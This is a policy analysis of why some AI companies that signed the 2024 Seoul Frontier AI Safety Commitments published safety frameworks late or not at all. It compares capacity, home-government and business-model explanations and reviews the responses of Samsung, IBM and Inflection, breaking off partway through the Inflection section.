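# Why some AI developers published safety frameworks late or never: evaluation capacity, home governments and business models

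## What the companies promised and which of them were late

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tests its models for, the level of risk it will not accept, and the steps it will take if a model reaches that level. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies made the same promise three days before that deadline. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. IBM and Samsung had published documents that fall short of a framework, and the other six had published nothing.

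All twenty companies agreed to the same text, so the differences in whether and when they published must come from the companies or their surroundings. Those that published late or not at all may have lacked evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, money, tools and outside help a developer needs to test its models for severe risks (the capacity explanation). Their home governments may not have pressed them to publish, or may have pressed them not to (the home-government explanation). Or they may build and sell models to which a framework's thresholds apply weakly or not at all (the business-model explanation). Choosing among these explanations requires an accurate record of what each company promised and when it delivered, which is more complicated than the totals suggest.

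### What goes into a framework

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI divide a typical framework into four parts. First, the developer identifies how its systems could lead to catastrophe, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control, and sets a threshold for each danger. Second, it describes the tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold. Third, it lists the safeguards it will add at each level of capability, including "red lines" at which it will stop training or releasing the model. Fourth, it explains who will make sure the company follows its own rules. The researchers count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill 10,000 people or cost society $100 billion, and they admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. No universal standard for acceptable risk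 exists, so each company sets its own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, is one example. (METR, a nonprofit that researches the safety of advanced AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.) The framework sets a threshold called High for biological and chemical risk, which a model reaches when it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development, whatever its plans for release.

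Three companies had published safety frameworks before anyone asked them to, so the promise mostly committed them to continue. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

### The text of the commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty and no procedure for deciding whether a company has complied.

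Under the first four paragraphs, companies agreed to assess their models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They also agreed to describe the mitigations that would keep risk below the thresholds and the process they would follow if a model reached one. Their strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

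Companies also promised to assign enough staff and resources to this work, report publicly on their progress in implementing it, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but should still share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments. To demonstrate all of this, each company was to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France".

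Publishing a framework was therefore only part of what the companies promised. A company could publish one and ignore it, or in principle test its models carefully without publishing anything. Nearly every count of compliance still starts with publication because outsiders can observe it.

### Where the wording leaves room

Each of the three explanations has a foothold in the text itself.

Paragraph V supports the capacity explanation. In it, the companies promised to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to assess risks, define thresholds and judge whether mitigations work, which would be unnecessary if they could already do these things. The preamble also refers to "the evolving state of the science" and allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change in public. But that allowance weakens the capacity explanation as much as it supports it. A company that could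 not yet run good tests could publish a thin first version and improve it later, so a lack of capacity is a better excuse for a weak framework than for a missing one.

The commitments refer several times to a company's home government, which a footnote defines as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". Companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", and the thresholds should fit the international agreements those governments have joined. Risk assessments should consider the results of evaluations, which home governments may carry out themselves. A company whose government took a close interest would therefore have help writing its thresholds that other companies lacked. But government input is expected only "as appropriate", and nothing in the text makes publication wait for it, so a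 company that heard nothing from its government had the same deadline as the others.

The business-model explanation rests on the fact that the commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems that can handle many kinds of work and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a company whose best model trails the leaders has no frontier model, so it has nothing to assess and arguably nothing to put in a framework. The British government plainly did not expect signatories to read the definition that way. Its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, announced that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks" where they had not already done so. METR has also drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers, so a company below the frontier had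 a template to copy. Smaller companies can still invoke the literal reading, and doing so gets easier as the leading models pull further ahead of their own.

The press release includes supportive statements from several companies that later published no safety framework. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, called it "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, said she was delighted to join and described her institute as committed to open-sourcing its language models. Statements for a summit press release are poor evidence of intent, but neither company disputed, when it signed, that the promise applied to it.

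### The twenty signatories

MLex (2025) reported that an updated British government document added four companies to the list of signatories on Friday 7 February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the California start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic had already published a framework in July 2024, but the other three had only a weekend to publish one before the Paris summit opened on Monday.

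The deadline fell at a summit that France had renamed the AI Action Summit and refocused on innovation and investment. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, participating organisations arranged the presentations of company safety frameworks themselves, in hotels around the city. A company that arrived without a framework would have had little reason to feel embarrassed at the main event.

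METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the best running record. It links to each framework and names the signatories that have not published one. In March 2025 it listed eleven published frameworks, with xAI's marked as a draft. By December 2025 it listed twelve, having added Nvidia's. Both lists kept IBM and Samsung separate. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

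The table sorts the signatories into four classes. A company is "on time" if it published its framework by the Paris summit and "late" if it published a finished framework afterwards. A "substitute document" is a company's response to the commitments that sets no thresholds for severe risks. "Nothing" means that the company had published neither a framework nor a substitute document at the last check.

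| Signatory | Country | Joined | What it published, and when | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, by March 2025 | On time |
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, September 2023 | On time |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, by March 2025 | On time |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, by March 2025 | On time |
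| Google | United States | May 2024 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, May 2024 | On time |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | *AGI Readiness Policy*, July 2024 | On time |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | *Frontier AI Framework*, by March 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, by March 2025 | On time |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | *AI Safety Framework*, by March 2025 | On time |
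| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | *Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | On time |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, between March and December 2025 | Late |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | *Risk Management Framework*, draft by March 2025, final version by December 2025 | Late |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of existing governance practices, by March 2025 | Substitute document |
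| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | On-device AI safety framework, by March 2025 | Substitute document |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None as of December 2025 | Nothing |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None as of December 2025 | Nothing |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None as of December 2025 | Nothing |
| Mistral | France | May 2024 | None as of June 2026 | Nothing |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None as of December 2025 | Nothing |
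| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None as of June 2026 | Nothing |

Half the signatories are therefore laggards, meaning they missed the deadline, whether or not they published later. A few of the classifications are debatable.

xAI is the hardest. It had a document in public by March 2025, and METR counted it among the published frameworks, with the word "Draft" beside the title. By December the word had gone. One can say that xAI met the deadline with an imperfect text, as the preamble allows. But a draft is a proposal about what a company might commit to, and the signatories had promised to demonstrate how they were already keeping their commitments. That seems a good enough reason to class xAI as late. A reader who prefers to count the draft should move xAI up, which leaves Nvidia as the only late publisher.

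Nvidia's lateness also deserves some leniency, because it signed three days before the deadline and no company could have produced a framework in that time without one already drafted. MiniMax and 01.AI deserve the same leniency for being late in February 2025, but not for the ten months that followed.

Cohere is classed as on time, but its framework is not far from what IBM and Samsung published. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds, meaning descriptions of the model abilities that would pose severe risk, in only nine. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have none. Naver does set conditions for halting a release, and Nvidia sets conditions for halting development. METR finds neither in Cohere's framework, which lists threats such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. METR did not draw the boundary firmly either, since a footnote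 in the March 2025 edition of its comparison called the IBM and Samsung texts "similar documents" to the frameworks. Cohere still counts as on time because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by deployment context, safeguards or other factors, and not only by model capabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the organisation SaferAI, also assess twelve frameworks. If Cohere were moved to the substitutes, the table would show nine companies on time and three with substitutes.

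### A stricter count

Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled all parts of the promise. Six received an F. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-, and the group judged risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the same results as six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short.

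METR's list and the Midas Project's tracker both put ten of the original sixteen companies in a group, but the groups are different. METR's ten had published something by March 2025, counting xAI's draft, while the Midas Project's ten had failed in some respect. Four companies belong to both groups because they had a document that did not do everything the commitments asked. The Midas Project named Meta, xAI and Mistral among its ten. Mistral had no document, but Meta and xAI did, so they are presumably two of the four.

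The tracker also helps to date the frameworks. It shows that six original signatories fell short altogether, and METR's March list has no framework for six of them: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The press release does not name the companies that fell short, but they are probably the same six. If so, the other ten had published something by 19 February, so Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver can be treated as on time, though some may have been a few days late.

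METR's looser test is more useful than the stricter one for explaining why some companies lagged. Observers will usually agree on whether a company published anything at all, while a grade for vagueness depends on the grader, and vagueness was nearly universal. The stricter test is still a reason not to give companies in the "on time" rows too much credit. METR similarly cautions that inclusion on its own list is not an endorsement.

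Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, so the claim on some wikis that twelve had done so by December 2024 cannot be right. Alaga and colleagues counted four published frameworks in September 2024, including one from Magic, which was not yet a signatory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, put the number at twelve or more in November 2025 and add that it had more than doubled during that year, which implies about five at the end of 2024. Most likely someone took the December 2025 total of twelve, which includes Magic and Nvidia, and applied it to the original sixteen a year earlier.

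### After December 2025

Of the eight companies that had no framework on METR's December 2025 list, later evidence covers only Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The other six are 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading developers twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists both Mistral and Z.ai as signatories of the Seoul commitments whose framework "is not published", sixteen months past the deadline. Z.ai's case is slightly more surprising, because the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), noted that the company was developing a plan for existential risk, and because it answered the institute's 2026 survey, which Mistral did not.

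The 2026 index also covers the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Neither has published a framework, but they did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they do not count as late.

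## What each explanation says and predicts

A company might publish no safety framework because it lacked the means, because nobody in its home country pressed it to, or because frameworks did not suit its business. To tell which, one has to know what else would be true in each case. Political scientists have argued for decades about why governments break treaties they chose to sign, and management scholars have asked a similar question about companies in voluntary industry programmes. Their work contains versions of all three explanations, and some of it tests rival explanations against data.

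### Too little capacity

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that countries rarely break treaties on purpose. They assume that governments tend to keep their agreements, though they admit that nobody can prove it. When a government falls short, they consider other causes before suspecting bad faith. The treaty may be too vague to settle what counts as a breach, the government may lack the means to comply, or the promised change may take a long time.

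Resources matter more for some promises than for others. Even a poor government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a promise to do something is harder to keep. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to report each year how much of these chemicals they consumed. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully done so. The members appointed a group of experts, who found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, and that most of these could not produce the figures without technical help.

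The Seoul commitments contain both sorts of promise. Any company can hold back a model it knows to be dangerous, but writing a framework takes people who can define and measure "dangerous" for the company's own models. If the capacity explanation is right, a late company should resemble the states that did not report, in that it is short of specialists and ready to comply once somebody helps.

The comparison has limits. Chayes and Chayes base much of their trust in governments on the careful drafting of treaties, which often takes years and lets each state find out what it wants and can manage. Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI joined at the last minute and had little time to find out what the promise would require. Chayes and Chayes also note that a report may be missing because the responsible office lacks capacity or because the government gives the job a low priority. Outsiders cannot tell which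 from the missing report alone, but low priority is the more likely reason at a wealthy company. The capacity explanation therefore also needs evidence about the company's means.

### Too little pressure

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that most countries keep most treaties but dispute the lesson, because governments may sign mainly the treaties they would have more or less kept anyway. They compare this to a school board member who wants to show that cutting rehearsals did no harm. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and in a district that made no cuts. The two orchestras make equally few, but she misses that her own has probably switched to easier pieces.

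Downs and his co-authors therefore measure a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without the treaty. They use a model of two countries to show why deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Each country charges tariffs of 100 percent, and the two agree to lower them. Both gain from the agreement, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other kept its word. The threat that the other side will retaliate by raising its own tariffs for a while deters cheating. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

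They also point to violations that lack of means cannot explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. A heavier ship takes more resources to build.

The Seoul commitments were shallow for companies that already had frameworks, such as Anthropic, but deep for a company that had never tested a model for severe risks, which would have to hire specialists and set public limits on its own products. Since the commitments contain no penalty, Downs and colleagues would expect companies to keep them where they were shallow but not where they were deep, unless someone outside imposed a penalty.

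The home-government explanation is that pressure to publish would come from a company's home government. That government can pass a law, attach conditions to a contract, or have a minister ask awkward questions. If it does none of this, a late company faces no penalty. If it thinks safety rules hold back national industry, publishing may even put the company at a disadvantage. Research on the European Union suggests that official pressure works on unwilling parties. Mbaye (2010) studied nearly 40 years of breaches of EU law and found that officials facing court proceedings could overcome a lack of political will to comply, but no court enforces the Seoul commitments.

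Pressure at home can also come from outside the government. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) summarises a global study of greenwashing, which means making a company's environmental record look better than it is. Companies with poor records were especially unlikely to greenwash if they were headquartered in a country with many environmental organisations or strong civil liberties and political rights. If the AI companies that published late cluster in a few countries, the reason could therefore be a lack of journalists and campaigners who would notice, more than government policy.

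### A promise that does not fit the business

The business-model explanation has a close parallel in the American chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices for safety and the environment, and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox studied its effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), and had to leave out ten participating companies, some of them oil firms, that did not produce chemicals by the study's definition. A company without chemical plants can accept such a code without changing anything, and does no harm if it ignores it.

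A signatory of the Seoul commitments could be in a similar position if its models are small, specialised or well behind the leaders, because the thresholds in a typical framework are far above what such models can do. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, face a different problem. Many safeguards require the developer to watch for misuse and cut off users, which it cannot do once people run the model themselves. Such a developer would have to promise in its framework to stop releasing models above some level of capability. A company whose business depends on open releases would then be promising to give up that business once its models reached that level.

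Vague wording makes a poor fit easier to excuse. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which prohibited import quotas. The Nixon administration wanted to reduce imports of Japanese steel, so its lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers limited their own sales to the United States. The United States had imposed no official quota, though others could argue about whether it had respected the spirit of the rule. A company below the frontier can use the Seoul definition of frontier AI in the same way.

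Some companies adopt a policy in form only. King and Lenox explain why Responsible Care made this easy. The codes prescribed procedures but set no limits on pollution, each company graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A substitute document such as IBM's or Samsung's could be adoption in form only, or it could be an honest account of the risks that the company's products do pose. Complete silence is harder to explain this way, because a company that cared only about appearances could have published a few vague pages with almost no effort.

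### Signing for the reputation alone

A fourth possibility is that a company signed for the sake of its reputation and never meant to publish. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that governments sometimes sign treaties, especially on human rights, to please a constituency at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying them out, but they think this is rare.

There is reason to think they are more common among companies. The chemical industry began Responsible Care to repair its reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent during the 1980s, and the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, had damaged every company's name. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. They suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen",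 since it makes good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

Companies that signed in Seoul gained much of the reputational benefit that day, when the British government's press release listed smaller developers alongside Google and OpenAI. A company that wanted only this had no further reason to act. But signing gave little cover to a company that didn't publish a framework, because anybody can see whether one exists, and METR and the Midas Project soon kept public lists. A company that cared about its reputation with readers of those lists would have published something short to get off them. So if reputation was the only motive, a company that published nothing must have been thinking of an audience that does not read the lists, such as investors or the officials who had invited it.

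This possibility is easy to abuse, because nobody outside a company can observe what it intended when it signed, and one could attribute any missing framework to bad faith. Like the other explanations, it needs a statement in advance of what evidence would count for and against it.

### Two precedents

European Union law offers an unusually large body of evidence on broken promises. In *Obstinate and Inefficient. Why Member States Do Not Comply with European Law*, Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) examined why some member states break it more often than others. They tested hypotheses from three schools of thought on more than 6,300 violations, first separately and then in combination. The enforcement school, which includes Downs and colleagues, predicts violations where a state benefits from breaking a rule and punishment is weak. The management school of Chayes and Chayes predicts them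 where a state lacks the capacity to comply. The legitimacy school predicts them where people do not accept the rule, or the body that made it, as rightful.

Their title summarises much of the answer, since "obstinate" describes a lack of will and "inefficient" a lack of means. In *Why noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) kept both elements, attributing differences in noncompliance between countries and policy areas to a combination of member states' voting power, their administrative capacity and political controversy around the EU. Mbaye, studying a separate set of EU cases, also found support for hypotheses from supposedly contradictory schools.

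The twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments are unlikely to be simpler than the EU's member states, so a mixture of causes probably explains their behaviour too. That mixture will be harder to work out, because ten laggards are too few for the kind of statistical analysis that can estimate each cause's contribution across thousands of EU violations. The answer will have to rest mostly on the details of individual cases. One advantage of studying the companies is that a missing framework is visible to everyone, whereas records of EU violations leave out any breach that nobody noticed or pursued.

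King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care is a better model for testing rival explanations because it sets out two predictions that could not both be true. If shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice can discipline companies without formal penalties, members should reduce their pollution faster than non-members. If companies join to hide behind the code, members should reduce it more slowly.

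To find out, they used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how poisonous it is, estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and line of business, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate. Adjusting for size matters because members tended to be larger than non-members, so comparing total emissions would have made members look worse than they were.

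Members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method gets little information from companies whose membership never changed. They add that members might have reported their emissions more honestly and so appeared dirtier at the start. They conclude more firmly that the programme did not make members improve faster. Over the same years, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The industry's rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the members' rate did not.

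The programme afterwards replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the chemical industry had been cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of who complies. King is describing his own field and, in part, his own influence, but his account agrees with what he and Lenox had proposed before the reforms.

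Companies had to accept the Responsible Care codes to be members, so the study covers what companies do after adopting a policy on paper. The laggards in the Seoul case had not adopted one. The study is therefore a better guide to how to test explanations, and to who joins voluntary programmes, than to why a company would publish nothing.

### Two kinds of test

Some evidence can only rule an explanation out, and some can come close to proving it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called these two kinds of test "hoop tests" and "smoking-gun tests", and David Collier's 2011 article on process tracing helped to spread the names.

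A "hoop test" is one that a true explanation must pass. If a company has no framework because it lacks capacity, it should not already have been running the tests that a framework describes. If it had published detailed results of its own biological-weapons tests before the deadline, the capacity explanation would fail for that company. If it had nobody to run such tests, the explanation would pass but would not be proven. The company might have hired nobody because its government never asked, or because its models were too weak to be worth testing.

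A "smoking-gun test" is one that only a single explanation is likely to pass. A letter in which a ministry asked a company to hold back its framework would come close to proving the home-government explanation for that company, because neither a shortage of staff nor an unusual product would produce such a letter. Finding no letter would be very weak evidence against that explanation, because ministries seldom put such requests in writing and companies seldom publish them.

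Most of what outsiders know about the signatories, such as their size, their country and the type of model they release, provides hoop tests, which can rule out explanations but do little to confirm them. The best substitute for a smoking gun is a change in one condition while the others stay the same. If a law took effect and a company published a framework within weeks, with the same staff and models as before, a shortage of capacity could hardly explain the earlier delay. This resembles King and Lenox's design, because the explanations predict different outcomes after the change.

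### The predictions

The table sets out what one should see if each explanation were the main reason for a company's lateness.

| Explanation | Who is late | What a late company publishes first | What it says | What would make it publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Companies with few safety staff and little outside help, in any country | A thin framework, with tests and thresholds to follow | It needs more time, more staff or better tests | Templates, money, or help with testing |
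| Home government | Companies from the same countries, whatever their size or products | Nothing, or a document written for domestic rules | It follows national law or policy | A law or an official request at home |
| Business model | Companies with similar products, in any country | A substitute document about the risks of its own products | The commitments are meant for other kinds of model | A more capable model, or thresholds that suit its products |
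| Reputation only | Companies that gained attention by signing and lose little when a list names them as late | Nothing, or the shortest text that stops the criticism | Warm words at the signing, then silence | Lost customers, or bad publicity among people it cares about |

The column on what companies say is the least reliable. "We need more time" sounds better than "nobody made us" or "we never meant it", so a company has reason to claim it lacks capacity whether or not that is true. A statement is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the company. The predictions about what would make a company publish best distinguish the explanations, but they can be checked only where something has changed.

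The explanations also predict different timing. If the late companies lacked evaluation capacity, they should publish one by one as templates spread and testing gets cheaper. If pressure from home governments matters most, several companies in one country should publish at about the same time, when a rule takes effect. If a framework fits poorly with a company's business, the company could go without one for years, until its models or the rules change.

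### Where the explanations overlap

A government may protect a company because of its business model. Suppose a country's best-known developer gives its models away, and ministers see those models as a source of national independence. They might resist any rule that could stop a release, and the developer would then face no pressure at home. Neither the business model nor the home government would have caused the delay alone. Researchers could test this by comparing the developer with companies in the same country that offer other kinds of product, and with companies elsewhere that offer the same kind. If both groups published on time, the combination caused the delay.

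The capacity and business-model explanations overlap because small companies usually have both fewer testers and less capable models. A count of late companies by size would therefore fit either one equally well. The informative cases are rich companies with modest models and small teams with very capable ones.

Governments also supply evaluation capacity, for instance through a well-staffed testing institute. If a company with that help publishes on time, the reason could be the help or the government's pressure to publish. Researchers can separate the two only where one is present without the other.

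A company partly chooses its own evaluation capacity. A developer with large revenues and no safety team has chosen to spend its money on other things, perhaps because nobody in its home country objected or because its customers never asked for safety work. The number of testers it employs therefore does not show whether it lacked the means to produce a framework. It is more useful to compare the cost of a framework with what the company could have afforded.

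## The laggards' own documents and reasons

Four of the laggards have issued documents or public statements that bear on why they published no safety framework. Samsung and IBM responded to the Seoul commitments with other kinds of documents, Inflection had written a safety policy before it signed, and Mistral has defended its safety record to journalists.

### Samsung and the other Seoul promise

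Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers on-device AI in consumer electronics, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance rather than in a data centre. The company's stated aims are to protect users' privacy, keep its systems reliable and guard against malicious attacks. Staff check the quality of the data they acquire, register it, and keep a standard record, or "card", for each dataset and model. Samsung uses public benchmarks to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and a red team deliberately attacks models to find weaknesses.

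The testers first agree with the developers on the likely threats and the scope of the exercise. They then choose benchmarks and design attacks, run these by hand and by machine in an isolated environment, and test again once the developers have dealt with the problems. Samsung mentions retraining a model that does badly or picking a safer one.

A safety framework would contain much of this too, but Samsung left out everything specific to severe risk. It does not discuss biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. It sets no level of risk it would refuse to accept, so no test result commits it to a specific action, and it does not promise to hold back a model it cannot make safe.

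Samsung has since described its framework as fulfilling a different promise. On its web page *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, last updated on 26 June 2026, the company writes that it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it around the Paris summit of February 2025, partly by announcing the framework. The page does not mention the Seoul commitments.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* dates from 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul commitments. Fourteen companies joined at first, and Cisco followed in August. Eight of the fourteen, including Samsung, IBM and Naver, had already agreed to the Seoul commitments, while the other six, including Adobe, Kakao and SK Telecom, had not.

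| | Seoul commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier AI | Responsible development, innovation and fair access to AI |
| Risk thresholds | Companies set them and explain how | None |
| If a company cannot reduce the risk enough | It does not develop or deploy the model | No such promise |
| Internal rules | Companies publish a safety framework | Companies put governance and risk management policies in place |
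| Deadline | The Paris summit of February 2025 | None |

Samsung's testing process roughly matches what companies promised in the Business Pledge, which was to have internal policies for finding and evaluating risks, feeding test results back into development, and responding to incidents. But the Pledge sets no date and does not require companies to publish anything, so Samsung could have kept it without releasing a "framework" in the month of the Paris summit. The Seoul commitments explain both why the document is a framework and when it appeared. The Pledge does not release Samsung from those commitments, because its members "recognize" them by name and promise to work in line with them.

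Samsung most likely wrote the framework because of the Seoul commitments, wrote it about the products it sells, and later linked it to the promise it fits. The last step could also have been careless, since the summit produced two promises with similar names and the staff who maintain the corporate ethics page may have confused them.

Either history fits the business-model explanation, under which a late company would be expected to write about the risks of its own products. But Samsung never argues in these documents that the Seoul commitments were meant for other kinds of model, so the idea that it believed this is a guess based on what it chose to write about.

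Limited evaluation capacity explains Samsung's case less well. Samsung had a red team, people who could model threats, and a governance council that reports important issues to a committee chaired by its chief executive. It is unclear whether any of these people could test a model for help with weapons. Samsung's nearest reference to such testing is its inclusion of "dangerous information" among the risks that its safety checks cover. But a company with that staff could have added a page explaining why a model small enough to run on a phone cannot pose severe risks, and what would change that judgment. METR's list of frameworks includes Cohere's, which has no capability thresholds, so the bar for inclusion was low.

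### IBM's summary of what it already did

IBM published its response, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), on 7 February, the Friday before the Paris summit. Unlike Samsung, IBM made clear which promise it was responding to. The document opens with a reminder that IBM signed the Seoul commitments, then gives more detail on how the company's governance "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives".

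Most of the detail describes things IBM was already doing. The company has principles for trust and transparency, an internal programme for tracking where its data and models come from, and a guide to the responsible use of its Granite language models. The guide, published four months earlier, describes four steps: preparing data, training the model, screening it for vulnerabilities, and improving it with feedback. A long list of partnerships, toolkits and research laboratories follows. IBM sets no threshold for any risk and describes no circumstances in which it would withhold a model.

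Aligning with a promise's objectives is less than keeping the promise, and a company that believed it had done everything the commitments required would probably have said so. But IBM does not claim to need more time or better tests, and it would have trouble making that claim, since it runs research laboratories and has released models for detecting risky prompts.

IBM does argue for openness. It writes that the science of safety is still developing, so many people should take part, and that open models let more of them find and fix weaknesses. This may well be right, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model would have to be before IBM kept it closed. A company that believes in openness can still answer that question. Meta and IBM founded an alliance for open AI in December 2023, and Meta published a framework on time.

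IBM's summary seems written to address its customers' concerns. The company sells to governments and to firms in finance, telecommunications and healthcare. These customers worry about biased decisions, where data comes from and whether a system will work as advertised.

An earlier set of commitments shows the same misfit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the American government had obtained from them, beginning in 2023. They used the companies' public documents to answer 30 yes-or-no questions about the commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent. Eleven companies, including IBM and Inflection, scored zero on the commitment to protect a model's trained parameters from theft. Wang and colleagues think some commitments suited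 some signatories badly, including this one, since several of the companies hardly develop models. They recommend addressing each commitment to particular companies or to a particular part of the industry.

IBM does develop models, so the example fits it only in part, and a change in wording that the study describes fits it better. The first companies to sign, in July 2023, made promises about models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When IBM and seven others signed that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the best the company itself had made. The September wording covers each new Granite model that is IBM's most powerful yet, even if it trails competitors' models. The governments that drafted the Seoul text returned to comparing models with the most advanced in the industry, which made it easier for companies like IBM to think the promise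 did not apply to them.

### Inflection before and after its founders left

Inflection, a Californian start-up, had written half a safety framework before the Seoul summit. Ahead of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, which it set out in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). An Effective Altruism Forum post, *thoughts on the ai safety summit company policies*, names the seven companies asked: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The six besides Inflection all published safety frameworks by the Paris deadline.

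Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is in some ways firmer than what Samsung and IBM produced later. The company wrote that a model that failed its internal evaluations could not launch. Its safety team was independent of the product and technical teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. The company had begun testing its models for biosecurity risk and was expanding its tests to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

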